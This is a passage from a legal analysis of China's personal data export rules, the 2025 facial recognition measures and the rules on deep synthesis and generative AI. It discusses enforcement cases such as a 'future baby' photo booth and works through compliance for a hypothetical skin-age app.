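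Companies on the list would have to store in mainland China the personal data they collect or generate there. The PIPL already requires this of companies above a size set by the CAC, so the main change would be a public list of the companies covered. The draft would also require the organisation managing each data centre to have a legal representative or an actual controller with Chinese nationality, and the centre to meet national policies and standards.

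On a literal reading, the draft does not require data centres to be Chinese-controlled. Because it uses the word "or", a foreign group could own the centre if its legal representative was a Chinese citizen. However, the reference to national policies could still allow regulators to exclude such a centre.

The draft would still let a large processor send data abroad by the same three routes if it truly needed to, and the existing exemptions would remain. The processor would have to examine the foreign recipient's safeguards and stop sending data if the recipient could not meet its obligations. An app on the list could therefore send 6,000 face templates to Paris under a standard contract, but it would also have to store its Chinese users' templates in China.

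The draft also supports the narrower reading of the separate consent rule, because it would require large processors to obtain separate consent for sensitive data and for exports when they process data "on the basis of individual consent".

The consultation closed on 7 September 2026, and no final version appears to have been published by early December. Reed Smith's *China proposes enhanced data protection rules for large-scale personal information handlers* (2026) interprets the draft as part of a strategy of regulating companies by size, because simplified rules for small processors took effect on 1 September. The CAC's notice gives the more modest aims of regulating how large processors handle data, protecting people's rights and encouraging the lawful use of data.

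### Penalties for illegal exports

For the first few years, companies that ignored the export rules mainly risked delay and uncertainty. Since 2025 the authorities have publicised several penalties.

In September 2025 the Chinese police announced that they had penalised Dior's Shanghai company after customer data leaked in May. They found that the company had sent customers' data to Dior's headquarters in France without using any of the three routes, properly informing the customers or obtaining their separate consent. They also found that it had not protected the data with measures such as encryption. The police did not announce the amount of any fine. The case suggests that a leak can lead investigators to examine a company's data transfers abroad as well as its security.

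In June 2026, the authorities fined the travel company Ctrip 10 million yuan, ten times the PIPL's maximum for an ordinary violation. If they based the whole fine on the PIPL, they must have considered the violation grave, though the fine was well below the maximum for grave violations.

Three months later, in a notice of 15 September 2026, the CAC described a case against an unnamed technology company in Shanghai. According to the notice, the company's Windows program had since 2022 collected more data than it needed about its hardware customers' computers, including how they were configured and how long they were used. The company sent this data to a data centre abroad, together with the names, phone numbers, email addresses, birthdays and passwords that users had entered at registration. It had not applied for a security assessment. The local CAC office ordered it to correct the violations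 and fined it, but the notice does not give the amount.

The notice does not explain why the company needed an assessment. The company may have exported ordinary data on at least 1 million people in a year. Or the passwords may have counted as sensitive, as they do in Beijing's negative list for retail and modern services, in which case 10,000 users would have been enough. If the second explanation is right, an app that exports face templates could get into the same trouble while still quite small.

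The legal risk has also grown. In 2025 China amended the Cybersecurity Law to increase penalties and extend its reach abroad, and the CAC completed its rules on compliance audits, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Data Privacy and Cybersecurity* (2026). An audit could uncover an unfiled export. The Provisions require local CAC offices to supervise exports before, during and after the transfer, and to order changes if they find a serious risk. A company that exports under an exemption should therefore record its annual count and its reasons for sending the data abroad.

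## The facial recognition measures, from the 2023 draft to the 2025 rules

The export rules treat a face template like any other sensitive data. Rules specifically for facial recognition took longer, although the PIPL had assigned the CAC to coordinate them in 2021. The CAC published a draft on 8 August 2023 and took comments until 7 September, according to Akin Gump's *Cyberspace Administration Publishes Draft Policy on Facial Recognition* (2023). It adopted the final version in September 2024 and issued it jointly with the Ministry of Public Security in March 2025. The measures took effect on 1 June 2025.

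China Daily's *Facial recognition concerns addressed* (2025) linked the measures to growing worries about privacy as the technology spread. Wang Manxi's *New Rules on Facial Recognition Released* (2025) reported that a CAC official also cited the public attention the technology had drawn. But the best-documented changes to the draft all made it less strict. According to Baker McKenzie's *China* (2025), the CAC wanted to avoid restricting the technology excessively and to balance protecting face data against innovation.

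### What changed after the draft

| Subject | Draft of August 2023 | Measures in force since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of method | Prefer a non-biometric method if it serves the same purpose | Face recognition allowed, but not as the only method if another serves the same purpose |
| Filing with the CAC | From 10,000 people | From 100,000 people |
| Security of systems that serve the public | At least level 3 of the state's graded protection scheme | No fixed level |
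| Analysis of race, ethnicity, religion, health or social class | Banned, with exceptions such as national security | No rule |

The first change affects the most people. Under the draft, a gym whose membership cards worked as well as face scans would have had to prefer the cards. Under the 2025 rules, it can put a face gate next to the card reader. It could also replace the card reader with a fingerprint reader, because Article 10 only requires a method other than face recognition. Members who don't want to give any biometric data might then have no other way to enter.

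Article 4 still repeats the PIPL's conditions, including that a company must have a sufficient need and use the method that least affects people's rights. A strict court could use it to restore the draft's preference for cards, but Article 10 seems to assume that a company may offer both cards and face recognition. Baker McKenzie considers the need sufficient if face recognition has practical value, such as better security or convenience. Almost any system that works would pass that test, so people would depend mainly on their right to refuse for protection.

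The higher filing threshold exempts many medium-sized operators. A gym chain with 15,000 members would have had to file under the draft but does not have to under the 2025 rules.

The graded protection scheme sorts computer systems into levels, with stricter security duties at higher levels. Article 14 requires encryption, security audits, access controls and defences against intruders, and otherwise refers operators to the scheme's general rules. A voluntary standard, GB/T 44248-2024, still recommends at least level 3 for face recognition services offered to the public. Operators of systems at that level or above must submit annual protection plans (Bird & Bird, *China Cybersecurity and Data Protection*, 2025).

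*China Restricts Face Recognition*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the draft's ban on analysing race, religion and similar traits. The final measures omit the ban and its security exceptions, possibly because they regulate only technology that establishes identity, so a rule on analysis has no obvious place in them. The omission leaves a gap, although the PIPL protects some of these traits, such as health and religious belief, as sensitive data.

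### Which technology the measures cover

Article 19 defines facial recognition technology as biometric technology that uses facial information to distinguish an individual's identity. It also defines verification and identification in their usual senses. An app that rates skin or guesses someone's mood does neither, so it appears to fall outside the measures. Hunton's *China Releases New Rules Regarding the Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) likewise describes the measures as covering the processing of faces to identify an individual. The PIPL still applies to face analysis whenever the person in the picture is identifiable.

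Adding a function can bring an app under the measures. If the French company's skin app offers face login, the measures cover the login but not the rating. If the app also computed templates to match a new selfie with last month's and show the user's progress, the measures would probably cover that too, because the app would be recognising the user.

A shop camera might number visitors and recognise them when they return, without knowing their names. The shop would have a weak argument that it has not established anyone's identity, because facial information includes data about people who are merely identifiable, and the camera searches many faces to pick out one person. According to Baker McKenzie, an ordinary video camera that does not process biometric data is not a facial recognition device.

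The measures apply only to processing inside mainland China and lack the PIPL's clause on foreign companies. If the French company compared its users' faces in Paris, it could argue that the measures did not cover the comparison, though the PIPL and the export rules would still apply. The measures do not exempt state bodies. Baker McKenzie gives, as an example of identification, a camera that helps detect criminals by comparing faces with a police database of fugitives.

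### Notice, consent and children

Articles 5 to 7 mostly repeat the PIPL's rules on notice, separate consent and children's data. Article 5 adds that companies scanning the faces of older or disabled people must follow national accessibility rules. A printed notice would probably not be enough at a gate used by blind residents.

Phone users can give separate consent by tapping a button, but a gate or payment terminal may not have one. Under the 2022 standard on face data, people can also consent by actively cooperating, such as by looking straight at the device, making a gesture or walking through a marked lane. Merely entering an area where cameras collect faces does not count as consent.

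Walking through the marked lane is the most doubtful of these signs of consent, because a traveller who follows the crowd may not have noticed the label. That would hardly be the specific and clear consent that the State Council's later regulation requires. An operator would be safer putting an equally quick lane without face recognition next to the marked one.

For children under 14, Article 7 requires a parent's or guardian's consent only when the company relies on consent. Article 31 of the PIPL has no such condition. As with separate consent, the measures support the narrower reading of the statute. Under that reading, a hospital that needs to identify an injured child in an emergency would not have to find a parent first.

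### Keeping faces on the device

Article 8 goes further than the PIPL. It requires companies to store facial information on the device that recognises the face and forbids them to send it out over the internet. The rule does not apply if a statute or administrative regulation provides otherwise or the person gives separate consent. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, omits both exceptions from the summary that introduces its translation, which makes the rule sound stricter than it is.

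A payment app that compares faces on its own server will usually depend on the second exception, so its consent screen should mention the upload as well as the scan. Otherwise, a user who agrees to "face payment" may reasonably assume the template stays on the phone.

The rule is stricter for a company that does not rely on consent. For example, an employer that stores dangerous chemicals may be able to scan workers' faces at the door because safety requires it. But to send the templates over the internet to a server at headquarters, it still needs either each worker's separate consent or permission in a statute or administrative regulation, and neither a business need nor a ministry's rule is enough.

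Article 8 also bars companies from keeping facial information longer than its purpose requires, unless a statute or administrative regulation provides otherwise. A gym should therefore delete a member's facial template when the membership ends, even if the member might return.

### The right to another method

In 2021 the Supreme People's Court gave residents of housing estates the right to enter without using face recognition. Article 10 extends the right to an alternative to other sectors. A company may not make face recognition the only way to verify identity if another method serves the same purpose, and it must offer a reasonable and convenient alternative to anyone who does not consent. A hotel that sent guests who refused face recognition to a desk open two hours a day would not meet the requirement for a convenient alternative.

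Article 10 does not fully explain what happens when no other method works as well. In that case the ban on face-only checks does not apply, but the duty to offer an alternative has no such exception. The two rules are consistent if the duty covers only companies that rely on consent. Under that reading, an employer with a genuine safety reason and a different legal basis could require a face scan.

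Other national rules on verifying identity by face take precedence over Article 10. For this exception, the official Chinese text refers to rules of "the state" in general, while Article 8 mentions only statutes and administrative regulations. A ministry's rule may therefore be enough to make a face check compulsory.

Many people would describe an entry gate as verifying who they are, and Baker McKenzie gives a visitor entrance as its typical example of verification. But a gate that searches the templates of all residents performs a one-to-many comparison, which Article 19 calls identification. A property manager could argue that Article 10 covers only verification and so doesn't apply to such a gate. Courts would probably reject this argument, since it would make people's rights depend on how an engineer had set up the gate.

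Article 12 forbids misleading, defrauding or coercing people into accepting face verification on the pretext of handling their business or improving a service. According to Baker McKenzie, a company could breach this rule by refusing to serve someone who does not consent to a face scan the service does not need.

### The state identity service

Article 11 encourages companies that need to know a user's legal identity to use state channels first, such as the national population database and the national network identity service. Companies that do so may not need to keep their own collection of faces.

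The CAC and other departments issued rules for the identity service in May 2025. As Bird & Bird describe it, the service gives a person a network number and a certificate, which they can use to register with an online platform without revealing their identity details in plain text. Platforms join voluntarily, but a platform that has joined may not ask for those details in plain text once a user has proved their identity this way.

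By the end of 2025, people had downloaded the service's app more than 60 million times and used it for 170 million identity checks, according to Xinhua's *违规收集使用个人信息 去年超千款App等被通报* (2026). That is fewer than three checks per download, so most people with the app probably use it rarely.

Using the service can reduce the number of companies that hold people's face data, but it also increases reliance on one state system. It therefore helps users who worry mainly about shops and apps but does little for those whose main concern is the state.

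### Public places and private areas

Article 13 repeats the PIPL's rule that recognition equipment in public places must be necessary for public security and clearly signposted. Operators must also reasonably limit the area in which they collect facial data. The article bans facial recognition devices inside hotel rooms, public baths, changing rooms and toilets, even for security purposes such as preventing theft.

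Article 13, read literally, would also ban terminals where customers pay for coffee by face, because public security does not require them. Lawyers who handle filings do not seem to read it this way. *Practical Guidelines for Facial Recognition Filing in China* (Guo Yulan and Guo Xuefei, 2025) lists face payment among the uses that companies must declare to the regulator. The article is probably aimed at equipment that scans whoever passes, not at terminals that customers choose to use.

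The measures do not define "public place" either. Baker McKenzie thinks office areas closed to the general public arguably do not count. On that reading, a laboratory on the fourth floor would not be a public place, but it is unclear whether the lobby would be.

A State Council regulation on public security video systems, in force since April 2025, also requires operators of cameras in certain locations to file with the local police, Guo and Guo explain. If the cameras recognise faces and the operator stores enough of those faces, it must file with the CAC as well.

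### Impact assessment and filing

Article 9 is more specific than the PIPL about the risks that an impact assessment must cover. The company must consider whether someone could leak, alter, destroy, steal, sell or misuse the face data, what harm would follow, and whether its measures to reduce that harm work. It must keep the assessment and its processing records for at least three years, and must repeat the assessment if the purpose or method of processing changes or a major security incident occurs.

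Most companies can keep the assessment in their own files. But under Article 15, once a company stores the facial information of 100,000 people, it must send the assessment to the provincial CAC office within 30 working days, along with a description of its purpose, methods, rules and safeguards. For large collections, this removes a weakness of the PIPL, which does not require companies to show their assessments to anyone in advance.

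Guo and Guo, who have helped several companies file, explain that a company counts people across all its uses but counts each person only once. Suppose 70,000 people log in to the French company's app by face, 45,000 pay by face in its Chinese shops, and 20,000 do both. If the company stores all these templates, it holds the faces of 95,000 people and does not yet have to file. When another 5,000 people enrol, its 30 working days to file begin.

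The filing duty depends on how many people's faces the company stores, however long ago it collected them, whereas the count for exports restarts each January. If the face templates exist only on users' phones, the company probably stores none, so even an app with millions of users might not have to file.

The CAC announced the filing procedure on 30 May 2025, two days before the measures took effect. Bird & Bird and Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration adopted guidance on filing of facial recognition technology applications* both give this date, though Huld's *Using Facial Recognition in China* gives 30 March. Companies that had already passed the threshold had until 14 July to file. That was the thirtieth working day after 1 June, allowing for the Dragon Boat holiday, and not an extended deadline as Huld describes it.

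Huld describes the procedure itself:

1. The company opens an account on the CAC's online system for personal data protection.
2. It uploads the forms and the impact assessment, with its registration certificate, identity documents for its legal representative and its agent, a power of attorney and a signed commitment.
3. Officials check the documents within 15 working days.
4. They accept the filing, return it for improvement or reject it. A company that gets its documents back has 10 working days to supply what is missing.

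The CAC's assessment template also covers who supplied the technology, where the company stores the data and whether it uses faces for automated decisions. Officials look closely at whether the documents are consistent, according to Guo and Guo, who advise companies to keep proof of consent and a count of the facial templates they store. A parent company may file for its whole group. It is unclear whether a contractor that stores 100,000 faces for its clients has to file.

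A company is normally already using the system when it files, and Article 15 does not require it to stop while officials check the documents, so filing is not a licence. If the filed information changes substantially, or the company stops using face recognition, it has 30 working days to report this.

In November 2026 the CAC opened a combined filing system for generative AI, algorithms, blockchain and "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for software that generates or alters images, sound and other content. The CAC's announcement does not mention facial recognition, so filings for it appear to remain on the separate system. A company whose app recognises faces and generates portraits may have to file on both systems.

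No national number of filings appears to be public. MLex's *Beijing enforces new facial-data filing mandate amid privacy push* reported on 9 July 2025, five days before the first deadline, that 69 organisations in Beijing were in the filing process. Biometric Update's *China toughens rules on private FRT while consolidating Beijing's digital rule* said their applications were still under review. That total looks low for a city of more than 20 million people, but some companies may have waited until the last few days, and one filing can cover a whole group.

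The authorities checked more than 80,000 places that used face recognition in 2025, according to a China Central Television report on the CAC's first annual review of personal data protection. Most such places are probably too small to need a filing of their own. The filings therefore mainly cover the largest collections, and regulators depend more on inspections and complaints to oversee ordinary gyms and housing estates. Article 17 lets anyone report unlawful face recognition and entitles them to hear the outcome.

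### Is the exclusion for training a loophole?

Article 2 exempts from the measures the use of face recognition to process facial information for research and development or algorithm training in mainland China. CSET's translators call this a loophole that allows "apparently unrestricted use" of the technology for these purposes.

"Unrestricted" goes too far. Article 2 sets aside only the measures themselves, and a departmental rule cannot cancel duties that come from a statute. The PIPL has no general exception for training AI models. Baker McKenzie call the position unclear but tend to believe that the general duties still apply. If they are right, the rules for a developer in China compare with those for a face login like this:

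| Duty | Face login on a company's server | Training a face recognition model |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis and notice | Yes | Yes, under the PIPL |
| Separate consent, if the company relies on consent | Yes | Yes, under the PIPL |
| Impact assessment | Yes | Yes, under the PIPL |
| Rules on exports | Yes, if the data leave the mainland | Yes, if the data leave the mainland |
| Storage on the device unless an exception applies | Yes | No |
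| Another method for people who refuse | Yes | No |
| Filing at 100,000 people | Yes | No |

Two of the missing duties would make little sense for training. A developer could hardly keep face data on the device that captured it, because training requires gathering pictures from many people in one place. Offering another way to log in would also be pointless, because training involves no login.

By contrast, a regulator could easily apply the filing duty to training data. Article 15 requires a payment company with 100,000 templates to report them, but not a developer with labelled portraits of 3 million people. The developer must write an impact assessment under the PIPL, but the CAC may never see it. CSET's criticism is fair on this point, because a leak of the portraits could harm more people than a leak from the payment company.

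The exclusion does not cover everything a company calls training. If a shop uses its cameras both to recognise customers and to improve the software, the measures still apply to the recognition. Training a model on templates that the French company collected for login would be a new purpose, so if the company relied on consent, it must first ask its users again under the PIPL.

The Chinese wording leaves it unclear whether the exclusion covers the training of any algorithm or only of face recognition algorithms. Baker McKenzie lists algorithm training separately from research on face recognition, which suggests the broader reading. On that reading, the exclusion would also cover a developer of image generators that used face recognition to group its training pictures by person.

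## Consumer AI features, 2022 to 2026: face swaps, AI portraits and face analysis

Software that swaps faces, generates portraits or estimates skin age usually doesn't need to identify the user. Most of it therefore falls outside the 2025 facial recognition measures, which cover only technology that distinguishes identity. The PIPL still applies, and since 2023 two sets of AI rules have added duties for apps that create or alter pictures of people. An app that only rates a face does neither, so its maker's duties come almost entirely from the PIPL.

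### Editing another person's face

The Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) took effect on 10 January 2023, more than three years after the face-swap app ZAO launched. Their definition of deep synthesis includes generating, swapping and manipulating faces, and editing personal attributes. A filter that makes a user look 20 years older would therefore count.

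Article 14 requires companies that offer face or voice editing to prompt their users to tell the person whose face or voice they are editing and to get that person's consent. The English translation calls this "independent consent", but the official Chinese text uses the PIPL's term for separate consent.

Suppose Li wants to put a colleague's face on a dancer. The app has to remind Li to ask the colleague first, but Article 14 does not require it to check whether Li did. A line of text above the upload button might be enough. Li's own duty to ask may also be weak, because under Article 14 users are to ask "in accordance with law", and Article 72 of the PIPL exempts people who handle data for personal or family matters. If Li makes the clip as a private joke, the colleague may have to rely on the Civil Code's protection of portraits and reputation.

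The company cannot use the exemption for private matters. It still needs a legal basis for processing the colleague's photo, and Li cannot consent on the colleague's behalf. The drafters probably settled for a reminder because the company cannot contact the colleague, but a cautious company would at least delete the photo as soon as the clip was ready.

Under Article 15, companies must also carry out a security assessment of tools that generate or edit faces, or have a professional body do it. The translation refers to "models or frameworks", but the Chinese text lists models, templates and other tools. A ready-made film clip that users can insert their faces into is a template in the ordinary sense, so it probably needs an assessment too.

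Other articles could lead a company to handle more personal data. It must verify users' real identities before letting them publish, though a phone number is enough and the app need not scan their faces. It must also review what users upload and what the software produces, by technical means or by hand, so even an app that deletes selfies quickly has to inspect them first.

Swapped or generated faces that could mislead the public need a conspicuous label. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) added more detailed rules on visible labels and on labels in a file's metadata. These rules took effect on 1 September 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*. Labels mainly protect viewers and do little for a person who did not want to appear in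 the picture.

### Training pictures and users' selfies

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023, apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A laboratory that builds a portrait generator but never offers it to the public is exempt from the measures, but not from the PIPL.

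Article 7 requires providers to use training data from lawful sources. If the data include personal information, the provider needs the person's consent or another basis in a statute or administrative regulation. The article has no exception for pictures posted online. A company that copied a million portraits from social media would probably have to rely on the PIPL's narrow legal basis for using personal information that is already public.

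This partly closes the gap left by the training exclusion in the facial recognition measures, because a company that offers its image generator to the public must have obtained the training pictures lawfully, regardless of how it sorted them. Article 7 mentions consent but not separate consent. However, as a departmental rule, it cannot lower the PIPL's standard for sensitive data.

For selfies and other material that users enter, Article 11 forbids the provider to:

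- collect personal data it does not need;
- illegally keep inputs and usage records that reveal who the user is;
- illegally pass inputs or usage records to others.

The provider must also respond promptly when people ask to see, correct or delete their data. Two of these bans are less useful than they look, because they cover only what is done "illegally" and the article does not set a storage period. The limit comes from Article 19 of the PIPL, which allows a company to keep data only for the shortest time its purpose requires.

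Article 9 makes the provider responsible as a processor whenever personal data are involved. This weakens the argument that a portrait app only supplies a tool and that its users do the processing. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can have other bodies take technical measures against it, which would probably mean blocking it.

### Miaoya's terms

In July 2023, a few weeks before these measures took effect, the portrait app Miaoya Camera (妙鸭相机) became popular in China. Users paid 9.9 yuan, uploaded about 20 photographs and received studio-style portraits. The original terms gave the company a free, perpetual, irrevocable and transferable licence to use their content anywhere in the world, including in virtual spaces such as the metaverse.

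Users objected, as ZAO's users had in 2019. The company apologised within days and rewrote the terms. It promised to use the photos only to create the user's "digital double" and to delete them automatically afterwards.

Miaoya's users had stronger rights than ZAO's. They could withdraw their consent under the PIPL, and the 2021 court interpretation let them challenge the term where it covered their facial data. But few people would sue over a purchase of 9.9 yuan, and the terms changed because of public anger instead.

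The promise to delete the photos leaves open how the company must treat the digital double. Apps of this kind typically adjust an image model to one user's face and store the adjustments as a file of numbers. The app can use this file to make new portraits of the user even after it has deleted the photos. The file relates to an identifiable person, so it is personal data, and the company should delete it when the user closes the account. It is less clear whether the file is biometric data, because the app does not compare it with other faces, but a thief could use it to produce any number of realistic portraits.

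### The performer in a face-swap template

A face-swap app combines a user's selfie with a template clip of a performer. Article 14 of the deep synthesis provisions does little to help the performer, because users who choose a clip from a menu rarely know who is in it and so usually can't ask for that person's consent.

In June 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ruled on claims by two models known for short videos in traditional Chinese dress. A company had turned their videos into templates without permission and charged users of its face-swap app for access. The models said this infringed their portrait rights and their personal information rights.

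The court rejected the portrait claim. The Civil Code defines a portrait as an external image by which others can recognise a particular person. The company had replaced the models' faces, and the remaining make-up, hairstyle, clothes, movements and camera work were not enough to identify them.

The personal information claim succeeded because it concerned how the company had made the templates. The company had collected videos showing the models' faces, and the software had to analyse and blend facial features to insert a new face. The models had not consented to this. The court ordered the company to apologise and pay compensation, although the public could no longer recognise the models in the result.

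The distinction is sensible, but it means that the more thoroughly an app removes a performer's face, the weaker the performer's portrait claim becomes, even if the app earns money from the rest of the performance. A personal information claim partly makes up for this, but it doesn't fit the loss very well, because the models' real loss was payment for their work. Copyright may be a better remedy for whoever owns the video.

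A performer would have a much stronger portrait claim if the app showed the original face in its menu, or if viewers could still recognise the performer after the swap. In 上海法治报's *一台AI互动拍照机，偷走了我的脸？* (2026), Peng Hui, a law professor at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, says that under an interpretation by the Supreme People's Court, using AI to turn someone's portrait into a virtual figure without consent may also infringe their portrait rights.

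In August 2025 a mini-program used a photo of a blogger called Chuchu as a face-swap template without her permission, according to *注意！这些场景，人脸信息容易遭到违规采集* (2026), an article in 浙江保密, a Zhejiang publication on state secrecy. About 161,000 people used it, and one of the resulting pictures received more than 16,000 likes. If those pictures kept only her pose and clothes, she would have a stronger claim over her data than over her portrait under the Beijing court's reasoning.

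Prosecutors have also distinguished between permission to use a person's portrait and permission to use their facial data. A half-marathon in Shanghai's Jiading district in 2025 had two official photo services whose mini-programs let people search for pictures by face. 检察日报 (2026), the national prosecutors' newspaper, explained that even if a runner has permitted the use of their portrait, turning the picture into a unique biometric code requires separate consent. Under the prosecutors' supervision, the services deleted more than 600,000 photos by 1 March 2026. A company that makes face-swap templates should not assume that an ordinary model release covers the software's analysis of the model's face.

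### The "future baby" booth

In April 2026, after a report from a volunteer, prosecutors in Shanghai's Huangpu district began looking into a free photo booth in a park. The booth took pictures of two people and generated a family portrait with their imaginary child. The prosecutor Chen Wen tried the machine and told 上海法治报 that it displayed no notice about collecting faces and did not ask for separate consent. Pressing the shutter was enough to take the picture and upload it.

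The prosecutors sent a formal recommendation to the authority responsible for the industry. The company then added a pop-up notice and an AI label, but Youth Daily's *拍照合影生成“未来宝宝”？* (2026) reported that problems with storage remained. In May the technical centre of the Shanghai procuratorate examined the machine and found more than 10,000 photographs, including test shots, accidental shots and clear pictures of passers-by. The company had also copied the photos to its cloud server without setting a date for deleting them.

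Visitors could get their portrait only through a WeChat mini-program, which required them to accept a combined user agreement and privacy policy. The terms allowed permanent storage and "secondary use". According to 浙江保密, visitors could not withdraw consent after entering the mini-program.

Reports differ on another of the terms. 上海法治报 prints it as "unconditional export", while *景区商场AI拍照机暗藏哪些安全风险？* (管 and 马, 2026), a report for the state broadcaster's news service, has "unconditional appearance on camera". The two Chinese expressions sound the same and differ by one character. "Export" would fit a privacy policy, where the phrase appears. But the company's main business included AI-generated short dramas, so it might also have wanted permission to put visitors' faces on screen. Either way, a blanket term would not count as separate consent.

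The prosecutors also opened a civil public interest case, in which they can act for people who may not know that a company has their data. They settled it without going to trial, and the company agreed to delete the photos, rewrite its privacy policy and let users close their accounts. It had deleted the photos and rewritten the policy by August, and the prosecutors closed the case in October.

They did not find that anyone had leaked the photos or trained a model on them. Chen argued that storing so many faces without limits was itself a harm to the public interest, and that a company in this business had a reason to use them for training. That is a reasonable ground for ordering deletion, but it would be a weaker one for compensation, since nobody had shown an individual loss.

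The authorities treated the photographs as sensitive facial information, and the published accounts do not mention face templates. This goes further than the 2024 guide's definition of biometric data. The prosecutors may have relied on the harm a leak could cause, or may have assumed that every clear picture of a face is sensitive.

Li Huaisheng, a law professor interviewed by 管 and 马, also applied the rules on facial recognition equipment, arguing that photos should in principle stay on the device and that entertainment does not meet the public security test for cameras in public places. His point about storage is doubtful if the booth only generated pictures, because the facial recognition measures would not apply. Article 26 of the PIPL gives some support to his point about entertainment, though the article fits passers-by better than people who chose to use the machine.

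Manufacturers told 管 and 马, who posed as the operators of a tourist site, that such machines generally had no consent step and stored pictures automatically. One sales employee said that whoever managed the machine could download all the photos in bulk. The machines cost between 18,000 and 30,000 yuan. Chen noted that operators often rent them for a short event and then remove them, which means a machine may be gone before a regulator arrives.

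### A skin-age app with its model in Singapore

In this example of how the rules apply, a cosmetics group's Shanghai subsidiary offers an app that estimates the age of a user's skin from a selfie. The app has 200,000 users in China, all adults, and each takes at least one selfie a year. Users log in with a password. The app links the selfies to a name and phone number and sends them to a group company in Singapore, which runs the model and returns the estimated age.

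The selfies are probably not biometric data, because the company does not use them to recognise anyone. But the company should treat them as sensitive, because it links them to names and phone numbers and criminals can exploit ordinary portraits. In a case published by the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court and retold by 浙江保密, two offenders collected strangers' photos online and used AI to make the faces nod and blink. They got past a shopping platform's face check and stole account data. The Huangpu prosecutors' view of the booth also supports treating the selfies as sensitive. If the app also detected acne or rosacea, the results could be health data.

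The app only rates skin, so the Cyberspace Administration of China's (CAC) facial recognition measures do not cover it. The company does not have to file with the CAC, although it has twice the 100,000 users that would otherwise require filing.

The rules on deep synthesis and generative AI do not apply to a skin-age estimate either, since the app does not generate content in any ordinary sense. Both sets of rules would apply if the app added a "see yourself at 70" feature. The company would have to assess the feature's security, label pictures that might mislead people, and remind users to ask a friend's permission before uploading their face.

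Before the app takes the first selfie, the company must complete an impact assessment that covers both the sensitive data and the export. It also has to inform users and, for most of what it does, ask for their consent:

| What the company does | What it must explain | Consent |
|---|---|---|
| Rates the selfie | Who the company is, why it needs a picture of the face, the risks, the storage period and the user's rights | Separate consent, unless the company relies on its contract with the user |
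| Sends the selfie to Singapore | The recipient's name and contact details, what it will do with the picture, and how users can exercise their rights there | Separate consent is the safe choice |
| Keeps old selfies to show progress | How long it keeps them and how to turn the function off | Separate consent, which the user can refuse |
| Trains the model on selfies | Who will train the model, for what purpose and for how long | Separate consent, which the user can refuse |

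Asking for consent to both the rating and the export avoids a dispute over whether the contract makes them necessary. The notice could be short:

> To estimate your skin age, we send this selfie to our group company in Singapore. It deletes the picture as soon as it has calculated the result. If someone stole the picture, they could use it to impersonate you.

The screen would also need the Singapore company's name and contact details, an explanation of the user's rights and a consent button that refers only to this use. The rating and the export should have separate consent buttons because they are separate acts.

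The company may train its model on the selfies of users who specifically agree to it. It cannot refuse to rate the skin of users who don't agree, because it can provide the rating without training on their pictures. The facial recognition measures exclude training from their scope, but the PIPL still applies to it.

If a user withdraws consent to training, the company must delete the selfie from its training set. Since withdrawal does not affect earlier processing, the company can probably keep using a model it has already trained, provided nobody can recover the picture from it. It should leave the selfie out of the next training run, so it needs a record of where each user's pictures are stored. It might be better to train on small patches of skin from the cheek or forehead that are not linked to an account. If nobody could trace these patches back to a person, they could count as anonymous,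 and the PIPL would then not apply to them.

The company needs the selfie for only a few seconds to produce the rating, and should then delete it in both Shanghai and Singapore. It can keep the skin age for as long as the user wants to see it. If the user turns on the progress function, the company may keep old selfies until the user turns the function off or closes the account. Selfies used for training need a fixed end date, such as the end of testing for the model version trained on them, because "until no longer needed" would be hard to distinguish from the booth's permanent storage.

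Sending the picture abroad still counts as an export if the company deletes it quickly. Under the CAC's 2024 rules, what the company must do depends on whether the selfies are sensitive data. If they are, it needs a security assessment, because 200,000 people is far more than the limit of 10,000. If users' first selfies were spread evenly over the year, the company would pass that limit on 19 January. If the selfies are ordinary data, a standard contract or certification is enough. The contract exemption might remove that requirement too, but the company should not count on it.

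The company should therefore apply for a security assessment and wait for approval before it sends any selfies. It would have to explain why the work must happen in Singapore, and having its servers there is not a strong reason. If it plans to use the selfies for training, it should say so in the application, since approval for rating skin might not cover that. Using a server in Shanghai would avoid exporting the selfies, as long as nobody in Singapore could open them, but the company's other duties would still apply.

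### The same app with the model on the phone

Now suppose the company puts the model inside the app. The phone takes the selfie, calculates the skin age and deletes the picture. Neither the selfie nor the result leaves the phone.

| Duty | Model in Singapore | Model on the phone |
|---|---|---|
| Export route for selfies | Security assessment, if they are sensitive | None |
| Notice and consent for the export | Yes | No |
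| Notice about the rating | Yes | Sensible, but perhaps not compulsory |
| Separate consent to the rating | Yes, if the company relies on consent | Probably not |
| Impact assessment | Yes | Sensible, but perhaps not compulsory |
| Deletion of selfies from company servers | Yes | Nothing to delete |
| Consent to training | Yes | Only if the user chooses to upload pictures |
| Filing under the facial recognition measures | No | No |

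The export duties clearly no longer apply. The other changes are less certain, because the PIPL does not directly address software that processes data on a user's own device. The company arguably still decides why and how the phone processes the picture, because it wrote the program. But it never receives the picture, so the 2020 Specification would not treat it as collecting one. The narrower reading, that the company does not handle the picture, seems better, since a company can hardly show someone a picture, correct it or delete it if it never had it.

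A short notice saying that selfies stay on the phone would still be worthwhile, because users can't see where a selfie goes and many will assume the app uploads it. The company should also test whether the selfies do stay there. An error report might contain the picture, another company's advertising software might have access to the camera, or the phone might include the app's files in an online backup.

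Some of the duties can return if the company exports account data. If the phone sends each user's skin age and account number to Singapore so that the group can recommend a cream, the export covers 200,000 people. Even if skin age is ordinary data, this exceeds the limit of 100,000, and the company needs a standard contract or certification. The same is true if it stores users' names and phone numbers in Singapore. It could avoid this by storing the accounts in Shanghai and having the app choose the cream on the phone.

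Running the model on the phone also has drawbacks. The model has to be small enough for old phones, competitors may be able to copy it, and the company sees fewer of the model's mistakes. The company could ask volunteers to upload selfies for testing, with separate consent. If it kept those pictures in Shanghai, it would need no export route.

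## Enforcement against the misuse of faces, 2022 to 2026

### Didi

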